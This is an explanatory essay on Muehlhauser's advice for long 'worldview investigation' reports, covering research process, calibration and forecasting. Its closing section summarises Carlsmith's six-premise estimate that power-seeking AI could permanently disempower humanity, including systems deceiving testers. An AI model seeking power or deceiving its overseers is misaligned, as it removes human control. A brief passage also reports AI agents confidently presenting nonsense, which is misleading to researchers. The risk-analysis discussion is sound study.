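# Luke Muehlhauser's advice on conducting worldview investigations

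## What the 2022 post says and why it favours long reports

A worldview investigation is a long research report that gives a tentative numerical answer to a very large question, such as when AI will transform the world economy or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI. Its staff wrote such reports to help decide where its money should go. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

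Luke Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, having previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists forecasting and animal consciousness among the subjects he then studied as a research analyst. In April 2022 he posted *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, which advises people who might attempt such an investigation themselves, on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The post takes a few minutes to read, and most of the method is in the pages it links to.

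### The problem and the definition

Muehlhauser starts by arguing that people working on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, lack what he calls strategic clarity. They cannot tell which intermediate goals would lower the risk and which would raise it. He thinks this problem is worse here than in work on biological catastrophes. As evidence, he notes that even effective altruists who worked on AI risk and cared chiefly about the long-run future disagreed widely on how soon powerful AI would arrive (timelines), how fast it would improve once it was close (takeoff), how hard it would be to make such systems do what people intend (alignment), and what success would look like.

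Suppose a funder is considering a grant that would help one careful AI company stay at the front of the field. If powerful AI is five years away, the grant could be among the best uses of the money. If it is forty years away, the grant's main effect may be to start a race early. A funder who doesn't know which timeline to believe can't tell whether the grant would do good or harm.

Worldview investigations are one remedy. Muehlhauser defines them as "relatively thorough" attempts either to reach an initial, all-things-considered best guess on a fundamental question of AI strategy, stated as a probability or a distribution, or to study one consideration that should noticeably shift such a guess. His sample questions include when people will build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution; how hard alignment will be; and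 which "theories of victory", or accounts of how the world gets through safely, are the most desirable and feasible. Several of the reports he holds up as examples qualify only because the definition includes studies of a single consideration, since they never answer a whole question of this size.

The idea was some years old by then. Open Philanthropy had used "worldview" to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour one kind of giving over another. In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Muehlhauser (2017) had listed some fundamental questions on which the organisation's giving depended. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, based partly on gut intuition, and admitted that he did not know what else he could do to narrow his uncertainty much.

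The term seems to have first appeared in public in early 2019, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced a new function "tentatively called" worldview investigations in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. His example of a belief to examine was that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wanted the arguments on both sides written down where outsiders could criticize them, and said it would be a major benefit if this changed Open Philanthropy's mind. He had not yet settled on long reports, and recorded conversations, summaries of them and work by contractors were all still possible.

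A year later, Karnofsky wrote more soberly in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the work had proved "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions drew on several fields but didn't fit the methods of any, so an analyst had to learn several literatures without expecting to master any, and had to keep judging which sub-questions to study in depth. The team had started on a number of AI questions but cut back to one: whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. It had three reports in draft and had hired one new person. Much of Muehlhauser's advice reads like lessons from those years.

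### The example reports

Muehlhauser's largest example is Open Philanthropy's series on when transformative AI will arrive. It runs to about 1,185 pages, or 355,000 words, counting appendices but leaving out blog posts and spreadsheets. Five reports make up most of it:

- Ajeya Cotra, in Biological Anchors, asked when it would become affordable to train a transformative AI, using estimates of the necessary computation drawn from biology.
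- Joe Carlsmith asked how much computing power it would take to match what the human brain does.
- Tom Davidson, in his report on "semi-informative priors", asked what odds a person should give to human-level AI by a certain year on very general grounds, such as how long researchers have been trying to build it.
- Davidson also asked, as an Open Philanthropy newsletter summarised it, whether AI could drive much faster global economic growth this century than history would lead one to expect.
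- David Roodman modelled the size of the human economy over millennia and asked where its long-run path leads.

The other two examples are single reports. Carlsmith's study of whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk is about 90 pages long. Muehlhauser's own 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake, is about 485 pages long. It bears on animal welfare strategy and has little to do with AI. It is also the only example for which he names a resulting decision. The report helped persuade Open Philanthropy to extend its animal welfare grants to fish.

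Carlsmith, who came to lead the team, has since given a fuller account of its purpose in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He remembers an early slogan for the hypotheses under study, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He puts the growth reports by Davidson and Roodman under "big", whereas Muehlhauser had counted them towards timelines. He also recalls the team's standard that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff should be able to follow their views on AI, and then either be persuaded or show them where they had gone wrong. The model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning on such things as the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets. The team knew that most readers would never check the reasoning, but thought it healthy that they could. This is a better argument for long reports than any in Muehlhauser's post, because a distrustful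 reader needs to see the steps, and questions like these involve many of them.

### The advice and the traits

Muehlhauser warns that these projects are hard to do well because they are large and open-ended, they require a model of many different phenomena, and there is little hard evidence. He calls them "wicked", a word for vaguely defined problems with no clear goal and no clear sign that anyone has solved them.

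The first of his six pieces of advice is to be bold. A researcher should directly tackle the big question that decisions depend on and try to reach a number, even though the number will be "unjustified in many ways" and will need revising. This takes some willingness to be criticised. In 2017 Muehlhauser had worried that consulting one's own intuitions for probabilities doesn't work on questions like when transformative AI will arrive. By 2022 he evidently preferred a poor number that others could correct to no number.

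Muehlhauser also tells researchers to seek advice early, especially from people who have finished this kind of work before, and to show them rough drafts while the direction can still change. Some will have no time, but he adds that they can easily say so, presumably to encourage researchers who are shy about asking.

The remaining four pieces of advice refer readers to other writing. For the research process, Muehlhauser names four essays by Karnofsky. "Minimal-trust investigations" is about studying a claim oneself, relying as little as possible on experts' conclusions. The others are "Useful Vices for Wicked Problems", "The wicked problem experience" and "Learning by writing". For writing up, he names a guide to reasoning transparency, the practice of showing readers how confident one is in each claim and why. He recommends *How to Measure Anything* for putting numbers on very uncertain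 quantities, and *Superforecasting* for forecasting. He offers almost nothing himself on how to choose a sub-question or how to keep going after months with nothing finished, and in effect leaves both to Karnofsky's essays.

His list of traits is more specific and also describes the job. He looks first for people who can break a badly posed question into the parts that matter most, find measurable proxies for its vague concepts, and produce structured arguments tied to evidence that will usually be weak. Rethink Priorities, a separate research organisation, has a team of almost the same name, and Fischer, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2024), in *AMA*, describe its work similarly, as turning philosophical and strategic problems into "manageable, modelable problems". Muehlhauser also wants at least moderate technical ability, enough to learn the basics of scaling laws (the regular way in which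 AI models improve as developers add computation and data) or endogenous growth theory (which explains economic growth by investment in ideas), though the researcher would still rely heavily on specialists.

Muehlhauser wants researchers who work quickly, in repeated passes, and skip side questions that are unlikely to change the report's approximate final number. In principle that rule reconciles thoroughness with speed, but a researcher often cannot know whether a side question would change the answer without partly investigating it, which may be one reason why Karnofsky's team found its judgement calls so hard. Muehlhauser also wants people who care about the decision that the research serves and who will keep discussing what to analyse next. Anyone strongly attached to the academic freedom to follow whatever is most interesting at the moment will probably be unhappy. He also asks for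 the habits taught in the works he links to: transparent reasoning, careful weighing of evidence, and calibration, which means that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

On the same day, Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, published a companion piece, *Features that make a report especially helpful to me* (2022), for people he might commission to do research. He warned there too that many desirable features of a report are not worth the resources they take, especially time.

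### Long reports or short papers

In a note, Muehlhauser makes the post's most contested claim, that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when done well. They may help with narrower, tactical matters, but a short paper cannot go deep enough to persuade people by itself, and it makes a weak foundation for later work. He says he learns more from "extended effort" analyses that often take one to five years of full-time work, such as OpenAI's papers on scaling laws and Saif Khan's papers on the supply chain for computer chips.

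Muehlhauser describes how Khan studied which countries could make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and what policies, including export controls, might follow from that. Khan did this work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had opened with a five-year grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, the largest of its AI recommendations for 2018. Muehlhauser was therefore judging work that his own employer had made possible. After one paper, and even after five, he could not tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress. Around the eighth, after about two years, he could see that Khan had tested most of the key premises and most of the considerations that might have defeated them. Together the papers made a solid but uncertain case for a particular set of policies, which Khan brought together in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* and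 *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*.

A commenter under the post found the claim about 100 pages large "and slightly odd", arguing that it comes close to saying that more research is better than less. The commenter added that research has long worked through narrow contributions that a community gradually assembles into a bigger picture. Khan seemed to be a counterexample to the post's advice, since many of his early papers were much shorter. He published each one, built on it, and wrote the long report once the picture had emerged. The commenter asked why the post didn't recommend that approach. Publishing concrete pieces first lets researchers get criticism along the way, learn which threads are worth pursuing, and put off deciding whether to write a long report until they have material for it.

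Muehlhauser called this a fair question and agreed that progress can be incremental, as it was in Khan's case. But he thought this "almost never" works when different authors build on one another's "minimum viable papers", his phrase for the smallest paper worth publishing. In his view, it works when one author or team puts together a fairly complete picture and carries the context and tacit knowledge from the early papers into the later ones.

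The commenter is right about Khan, and could have added that OpenAI's scaling-law work was also a series. Both of Muehlhauser's models of extended effort therefore came out in instalments. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, one of his three examples of the genre, is under 100 pages, so page count cannot be what matters. The story of the eight papers is awkward too, because if an attentive reader could not see the progress after five of them, a single short paper's seeming to contribute little is poor evidence that it contributes little.

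These points don't refute Muehlhauser's reply, because he now makes a claim about authorship rather than length. That claim is plausible, but he supports it only with his impression as a grantmaker who reads a lot of such work, and he names no chain of papers by different authors that failed. The Open Philanthropy reports fit his view. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's estimates for the brain, and Davidson later extended Cotra's model into a forecast of takeoff. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. But the three were colleagues who could talk to one another, and their success does not show that strangers would have failed.

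A researcher can act on both positions. Muehlhauser gives a good reason to stay with one question for years, or to join a team that will, and the researcher can still publish along the way, as the commenter suggests, so that criticism of an early piece can catch a mistake before later ones depend on it. Muehlhauser's advice to circulate scrappy drafts has the same purpose, but hand-picked readers are fewer and friendlier than the public.

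Davidson has since worked in roughly this combined way. He is now at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists eight separate pieces, some with co-authors, published between 17 March and 4 April 2025 on whether AI could speed up its own progress and what might stop it. He published another with Tom Houlden in August 2025 on how fast and how large such an acceleration would be.

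This team has largely dispersed, which matters if the value of long work lies in what a team carries from one project to the next. Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025 and works on the constitution for its Claude models, the document that sets out how they should behave. Karnofsky is also there, working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Cotra is at METR, an evaluation group, where she assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Roodman, who was never formally on the team, remains at Coefficient Giving, where he looks for faults in the research behind possible grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*.

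Muehlhauser also stayed. He leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy and has been handing American AI policy to a new colleague, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He does not appear to have publicly revised the 2022 advice or defended it beyond that one reply.

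## How to scope the question and keep a long project moving

The four essays that Muehlhauser recommends first appeared on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes digging into a claim until he can keep up with experts, at least on the narrow part he has studied. He and his colleagues at GiveWell did this for the claim that insecticide-treated bednets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. They read the original trials and learned that researchers had worked intensively to make sure people used the nets, in some cases visiting daily, and that the most recent trial had ended in 2001. So they also studied how people use nets today and whether mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide. They found that the usual case for bednets mostly held up.

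These investigations take so long that Karnofsky can do them only occasionally, and he says 99% of his beliefs still rest on trusting someone. They help him decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject closely, looks for people who reason well about that part, and relies on them for the rest. Anyone investigating AI timelines has to do something similar, because the question involves computer hardware, economics and neuroscience. Nobody can check all of it, and much of the difficulty is in choosing which parts to check.

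### Writing the conclusion first

Karnofsky's answer, in *Learning By Writing*, is to write down a conclusion almost at once and use it to decide what to read. He picks a claim that would be important if true and isn't obviously wrong, then reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side. Long before he is qualified to have an opinion, he writes one down and defends it. He then lists the weaknesses in his case, picks a sub-question to read about, and revises his claim or switches sides. He repeats this cycle many times, starting each round by writing down and defending his current view. Once he can no longer easily find serious flaws in the argument himself, he brings in other people's criticism.

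He used this process to ask whether human life has steadily improved. After reading parts of two optimistic books and some of their critics, he wrote that life had improved throughout history and that hunter-gatherers fitted the trend because they were very violent. Writing this down helped him see where the claim was weak. He had many charts for the last few hundred years, so studying any one of them closely would barely affect the claim. But he had only skimmed the debate about hunter-gatherer violence and had looked at no other part of hunter-gatherers' lives, so he read about them next. Someone who first tried to understand both sides of every sub-debate could have spent months on the charts.

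He soon reversed the hypothesis, writing that hunter-gatherers had got gender relations and mental health right and that agriculture had ruined both. He sometimes argues the opposite case to see how well it holds up, and he did so here without being convinced by the evidence. Looking for the best evidence on each side led him to two confusing debates, about gender relations and violence, and he now thinks both of his early hypotheses were wrong.

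An early hypothesis could easily bias later reading, and Karnofsky's main protection against this is switching sides. He admits that it is hard to notice when his view has changed and to stay open to a radical change of direction. A commenter on LessWrong, where Karnofsky's essay was also posted, had the opposite worry, that a very open-minded person might change sides forever. Karnofsky's stopping rule is partly about effort, since he stops when the draft is about the best he can do without a lot more work. This is sensible, but it leaves the researcher to judge how much more work the question deserves.

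### The GiveWell case

Karnofsky's fullest example of that judgement going wrong comes from 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. He writes in *The Wicked Problem Experience* that they had invited charities to apply for $25,000 grants, had chosen a favourite, and only had to explain on their website what the ranking meant. He had explained it aloud to Hassenfeld that morning and expected just to write down what he had said.

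His first version, that GiveWell had identified the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, was too strong. He had no idea how to compare these charities with cancer research, and GiveWell conceded on its page about its top choice, Population Services International, that the charity's sales figures and surveys did not conclusively show any impact. GiveWell was more confident in its understanding of two other charities.

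The second version was accurate, but Karnofsky couldn't see why anyone would want to read it. In it, he explained that GiveWell had arbitrarily chosen to focus on saving lives in Africa, emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, analysed 12 finalists, and liked one best. The best charities might well be among those that hadn't bothered to answer a cold email from an unknown funder.

He gave up for a while, then came back with a third version: GiveWell's top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact and room for more funding, ranked by estimated cost-effectiveness. The charities were the same, but the claim about them was now useful. It also needed more support, because the charities that had ignored his emails might have good evidence on their websites. He decided to look at all 48. He got through six in the first hour and estimated that the job would take eight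 hours.

Then he reached a water charity that had a map of its wells and some references to academic literature, and he wasn't sure whether that counted. Two weeks later he was reading papers on wells, iron supplements and community health workers, and had covered only ten more charities. He gave himself one more week to rush through the rest, and by the end of it he was 60% of the way through the list.

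Karnofsky calls this search for a better claim "hypothesis rearticulation". The researcher finds that the current claim is wrong and needs another that is coherent, important if true, and possible to argue for. In hindsight he thinks he should have sidestepped the points he was trying to prove, perhaps by rewording a sentence. His estimate was also bound to be wrong, because he based it on websites with nothing on them, which take minutes to dismiss. He hadn't decided beforehand what would count as good evidence, so the quick check became a literature review at the first borderline case.

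Karnofsky reconstructed the story from memory long afterwards and says it is probably not literally accurate. He also calls the finished product "pretty bad". It had no top charities and very little method in common with GiveWell's work a few years later, when GiveWell began to direct large amounts of money. Karnofsky finds this encouraging, since a first report only has to move the discussion forward a step. A less generous reader could take it as a sign that the process hadn't worked very well.

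One reader on the EA Forum suggested, without fully endorsing the objection, that choosing charities was never a wicked problem. A donor could read the existing research on global health, use quick rules of thumb to find the best interventions, and see which charities could do more with more money. The reader said that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, had picked the Against Malaria Foundation much faster this way, and that the philosopher Peter Singer's recommendations were not much worse after fairly little research. Karnofsky, in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, answered that he believed Giving What We Can had taken that recommendation from GiveWell, and that Singer generally hadn't recommended GiveWell's top charities until GiveWell did. He granted that a much quicker approach often gets a researcher part of the way, but thought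 the details mattered more as the stakes rose, partly because so much money depended on them and partly because people can game a quick method more easily.

That is a large concession, and a small donor in 2007 might have done well enough with the quick approach. The objection is weaker against AI forecasting, as the reader acknowledged when suggesting a possible reply. A charity researcher can start from randomized trials of bednets, but there are no comparable trials for forecasting transformative AI.

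### Changing the thesis and leaving things out

In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, the last of the four essays, Karnofsky argues that many of the most careful people fail by trying to do everything properly, as planned and on time. He recommends some laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation to counter this.

The lazy response to a hard sub-question is to change the thesis so it no longer depends on the answer. Karnofsky couldn't establish how quality of life changed around the world between the years 0 and 1000, so he called the period a "mystery" and argued against being confident in any of the tempting stories about it. This saves a lot of work, but it has a limit in a worldview investigation, because a funder who asks when transformative AI will arrive still needs a probability. A researcher who always switches to an easier claim may finish with a sound report that doesn't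 help anyone decide.

A gentler option is to postpone the question. GiveWell's reports used to end with a long list of questions for further investigation. Sometimes a colleague got stuck on a question such as whether free bednets lead governments to spend less on bednets. Karnofsky would ask whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on it, or write their best current guess in a few sentences, add the question to the list and move on. Sometimes the 100 hours were worth it. He thinks GiveWell got to nearly all of the questions over several years.

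He also recommends working from an outline of the whole argument from the start. It should set out each point the researcher hopes to show, the kind of evidence that would show it, and the conclusion that would follow. Ideally, someone else reads it and agrees that the report would be valuable if the researcher could defend every point as described. The outline is only a guess, so when a point fails, the researcher should redo the outline before investigating further, because the new plan may not need that point. In the GiveWell case, this would have meant stopping at the water charity.

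Researchers should also keep re-estimating when they will finish, based on the pace of the sections they have done rather than the date they had hoped for. People often study the first two or three sub-questions very thoroughly without noticing that the same care throughout would take years, or even decades. Cotra advises authors to immediately write the shortest version of what they currently believe instead of leaving "[to do]" in a draft. A blank makes it harder to estimate the remaining time, and the author may later find that they can't defend the missing point and that much of the surrounding text relies on it.

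Changing the thesis late in a project can require a lot of rewriting, as the *AI 2027* team found. *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone and a more hopeful one. It is a narrative with forecasts attached, so it is only loosely comparable to the Open Philanthropy reports, but it took a similar effort. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024, over a year before publication. When the team began, the timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, though the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant so much rewriting that they made few changes. The figures for computing power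 were easy to adjust because little of the story depended on them.

Earlier in the project, the authors could still throw work away, and they scrapped one complete version and started again. Lifland recalls that they spent some time trying to write a good ending that didn't require humanity to solve alignment during a slowdown of two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. They learned from the attempt how much geopolitical good luck a longer slowdown would need. This is close to what Karnofsky means by learning through writing, although they could have changed the date with less work if they had built the report around a spreadsheet.

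No field sets a standard of rigor for questions this broad, so Karnofsky decides whether a report is rigorous enough by estimating how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is significantly off in a particular direction, or far less robust than the author claimed. "A-hardness" is the fewest hours that anyone in the world would need. "B-hardness" is the fewest that any reasonably accessible person would need, including someone very well informed, and "C-hardness" is the time needed by a fairly smart critic who doesn't know the subject. He recalls that GiveWell kept donors better once its staff could answer an hour of their questions satisfactorily, and guesses that its C-hardness was by then at least 10 hours. Reaching that level was the first target, and he now puts GiveWell's A-hardness at over 100 hours.

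An author can improve all three figures by claiming less. Karnofsky notes that when a report claims little rigour, a critic often has to show that it is basically noise. The second GiveWell draft would have scored very well. The test is therefore useful only after the author has settled on a claim worth defending.

### Whom to ask, and when

The essays seem to give conflicting advice about feedback. The eight steps put outside criticism last, while Muehlhauser tells researchers to share scrappy drafts early. *Useful Vices* mostly settles this by adding a different kind of feedback, from a manager or peer who knows the topic and has done similar work. Karnofsky would have researchers constantly stop to consult that person. They might say that their arguments for a claim aren't turning out very good, or ask whether a point deserves a deep investigation. They might also admit that they dread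 the next section and don't know why. Many people hesitate to admit this, but Karnofsky often thinks doing so is exactly right.

The colleague is less attached to the original plan and can ask how long this sort of work usually takes, while the researcher is wondering whether an incredible effort would save the schedule. Hassenfeld did this for Karnofsky at GiveWell. Karnofsky estimates that he ended up about three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he himself had originally intended, so his original plan was about nine times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted. These conversations leave the researcher vulnerable, so Karnofsky asks managers to be nonjudgmental and not to hold people to their original goals.

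It helps to tell reviewers of a rough draft what to look for. An AI governance researcher who commented on the essay suggested opening with a note that the opinions are provisional, that the author wants strong arguments against them, and that small details can wait.

People who work alone get much less of this. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that work on big, poorly defined questions about the future has no clear feedback loops and that there won't always be more experienced researchers to ask. In an October 2025 discussion under Lizka's *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a researcher who had spent a couple of years on independent and ad hoc work in AI governance reported doing far better work at Forethought, on more important questions. Another described two people at a whiteboard trying to make sense of a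 confusing issue, and a third mentioned weekly comments on unfinished drafts. The post was meant to attract applicants, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but several commenters were frank about the drawbacks. The one who described the whiteboard had previously done empirical research and sometimes missed being able to check the work against reality.

Colleagues also share blind spots. The same newcomer worried that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber", and Lizka thought much of its work relied on a narrow group of views about AI, partly because people deferred to the same few thinkers. A colleague agreed that most of the team held similar views but doubted that deference was the main cause. Either way, a reviewer who shares an assumption is unlikely to question it. Karnofsky had this problem in 2007, when claims that seemed fine in conversation with Hassenfeld turned out to be weak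 once he wrote them for strangers who didn't share their premises. *AI 2027* drew on a wider group through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario, and comments from over 100 people.

### Deadlines and stamina

GiveWell meant to publish recommendations in five areas by Thanksgiving 2007. The founders worked through the night and cut huge amounts of planned content, but they didn't publish the first area until 6 December. The second followed not long after. They hoped to finish the other three in January but finished them around May. Karnofsky says they missed the deadline because they had no idea how much work was ahead.

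He still sets deadlines, because without them people do everything in too much depth and take far too long. Early in a project, he treats a deadline as the date by which he should be able to set a better one. A researcher who sets a deadline of 1 July might by then have finished a third of the sub-questions, see that the rest would take until September, and narrow the project. Karnofsky makes his own early deadlines absurdly short. He tells himself that a piece needs 30 hours when he knows that a first draft is months away, because pretending to be nearly done makes him state his key premises. He forgives himself completely when he misses the date.

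Muehlhauser advises against heroic efforts to catch up, which can leave a researcher exhausted and no nearer the end. The next task may also feel frightening because it is a bad idea. He prefers "jogging", which means making at least a little progress on 95% of days and in every week. Early on, only a few hours of solid work a day may be realistic. He tells effective altruists in particular to plan on normal hours, ordinary distractions and as much holiday as other productive people take.

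His own output is very uneven. A 15-page draft often takes him four hours of failing to write the first paragraph, an hour to write it, another hour stuck, an hour for the rest of the page, and four hours for the remaining 14 pages. Nearly half of those 11 hours produce nothing visible. Someone who has finished several projects can recognise this as normal, but a beginner can't easily tell a slow start from a failing project or from work that doesn't suit them. 80,000 Hours suggests first spending 10 or 20 hours on one research question, which gives a beginner some idea without taking much time.

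### Who should use the shortcuts

All of this advice is based on practitioners' experience. Karnofsky offers no comparison with researchers who worked differently, and his examples are mostly his own projects. The comments on LessWrong are mostly testimonials. One reader found Karnofsky's essays on research directly applicable to their own work, while another had meant for two years to try learning by writing and still hadn't. The advice about estimating from actual pace is easy to believe without a trial, since it is only arithmetic. It is much less certain that early hypotheses lead to more accurate conclusions.

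Karnofsky also intends his shortcuts only for people who already study both sides in detail and then punish themselves for missing impossible deadlines. He thinks most people who "investigate" important questions write down something they believe, cite evidence they haven't examined closely, and publish without considering the best counterarguments. He would give them very different tips.

AI agents make careless research easier. In *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research*, Kinsella, an economist who wants to get good at research with agents, finds it "extremely easy to do badly". The agents will write papers using data they didn't gather properly, and confidently predict nonsense. 80,000 Hours expects that AI tools may help with the larger strategic questions over time, but thinks it unwise to count on automating that research soon because AI's abilities are so uneven.

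An agent could probably get through 48 charity websites in an afternoon, which would have saved Karnofsky weeks. Someone would still have to decide whether a map of wells counts as proof of impact. Karnofsky also asked himself what he was doing because the search was taking more and more time and effort. A researcher who can read with almost no effort may take longer to notice that the sub-question doesn't matter.

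## How to reach and report a number when evidence is thin

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser hardly says why researchers should finish with a number that they can't fully justify. One reason, from his earlier writing, is that people read words like "plausible" differently. Two colleagues can agree that a catastrophe is plausible when one means 2% and the other means 40%, and they may not notice the difference until they have to agree on a budget. Another reason, from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, is that people who care about the future bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down the odds.

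Muehlhauser leaves the method to the two books he recommends.

### Ranges, parts and the value of more research

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) that a measurement only has to reduce uncertainty. Someone who knows very little about a quantity can still give a range for it. Hubbard asks for 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated person's ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. Most people start out far too confident and give ranges that are too narrow.

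His test is a choice between two bets. You can win $1,000 if the true value falls inside your range, or spin a dial that has a 90% chance of paying $1,000. If you would rather spin the dial, you are less than 90% confident in your range and should widen it. Hubbard trains people with rounds of trivia questions and immediate feedback, and finds that most get close to calibration quite quickly.

When a quantity is hard to estimate directly, Hubbard splits it into parts. He follows the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked students to estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago. They could start from the city's population, then guess how many households own a piano, how often people have pianos tuned, and how many pianos a tuner can tune in a year. Each part is easier to guess than the whole, and estimating them separately shows which is the most uncertain.

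Hubbard's test for further research is whether the result could change a decision, so the most uncertain part of a question doesn't necessarily deserve more study. For example, suppose a $10 million grant would do $20 million worth of good if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, and no good otherwise. A funder who thinks this 70% likely should make the grant, because the expected net gain is 0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $10 million, or $4 million. Knowing the arrival date for certain would save the $10 million in the 30% of cases where the grant is a mistake, so that knowledge is worth $3 million, and no study of timelines should cost more than that for this grant alone. The grant breaks even at 50%, so a sub-question that could at most lower the estimate from 70% to 60% has no value here because the funder would make the grant anyway.

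Hubbard's rule is stricter than Muehlhauser's, which is to skip side questions unlikely to change the report's final number, since that number can change a lot without changing what anyone does. But Hubbard's rule is hard to apply to a worldview investigation, because the report will inform many decisions and its author knows only a few of them in advance.

### Base rates, small updates and scores

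The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote *Superforecasting* (2015) about a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, and a small group, called superforecasters, did much better than the rest year after year.

Superforecasters tend to begin with a base rate. To forecast whether a certain government will fall this year, they first look up how often similar governments fall, then consider what is special about this one. They also revise their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors applies the base-rate step to human-level AI, where the difficulty is deciding which past projects it resembles.

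The tournament also gave everyone a Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, people learn how well calibrated they are.

Scoring forecasts is the hardest practice to apply to AI strategy. Most tournament questions resolved within about a year, and Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A researcher can practise on short-range questions and hope the skill carries over to forecasts about 2070, but nobody can check this in time for the answer to be useful.

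### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how likely it is that AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. He splits this question into six smaller ones.

His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

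| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
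| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

He put very different amounts of work into the numbers. The 65% for feasibility comes from a forecast of AI progress, based partly on Open Philanthropy's other investigations, that he doesn't argue for in the report. He says he hasn't thought much about the 95%. Most of the report is about the premises in between. On incentives, for example, he gives a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work that seems to need a planning agent.

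He gives the premise about alignment only 40% because developers just need a system that behaves well on the inputs it will actually receive. He expects it to be very difficult to build one that would never seek power on any input, but he also expects ordinary testing to expose many bad systems unless they actively deceive their testers. If developers do end up with flawed systems that are tempting to deploy, he thinks expensive failures become likely. Even then, $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity might still recover control.

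Carlsmith also tested how much his answer depended on his inputs. Low estimates throughout gave about 1%, and high ones gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The table can also show where more research might matter. If the loss of human power were certain to be a catastrophe, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%, whereas it would rise to nearly 13% if alignment were certain to be the harder path. A funder who would act on any risk above 1% might not need to settle either question.

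In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the six premises with it, so readers can't tell which of them he had revised.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews, and twelve reviewers let it publish theirs, two of them anonymously. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest was almost four million times the lowest. The median was about 3%. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's original 5%, and five gave estimates above it.

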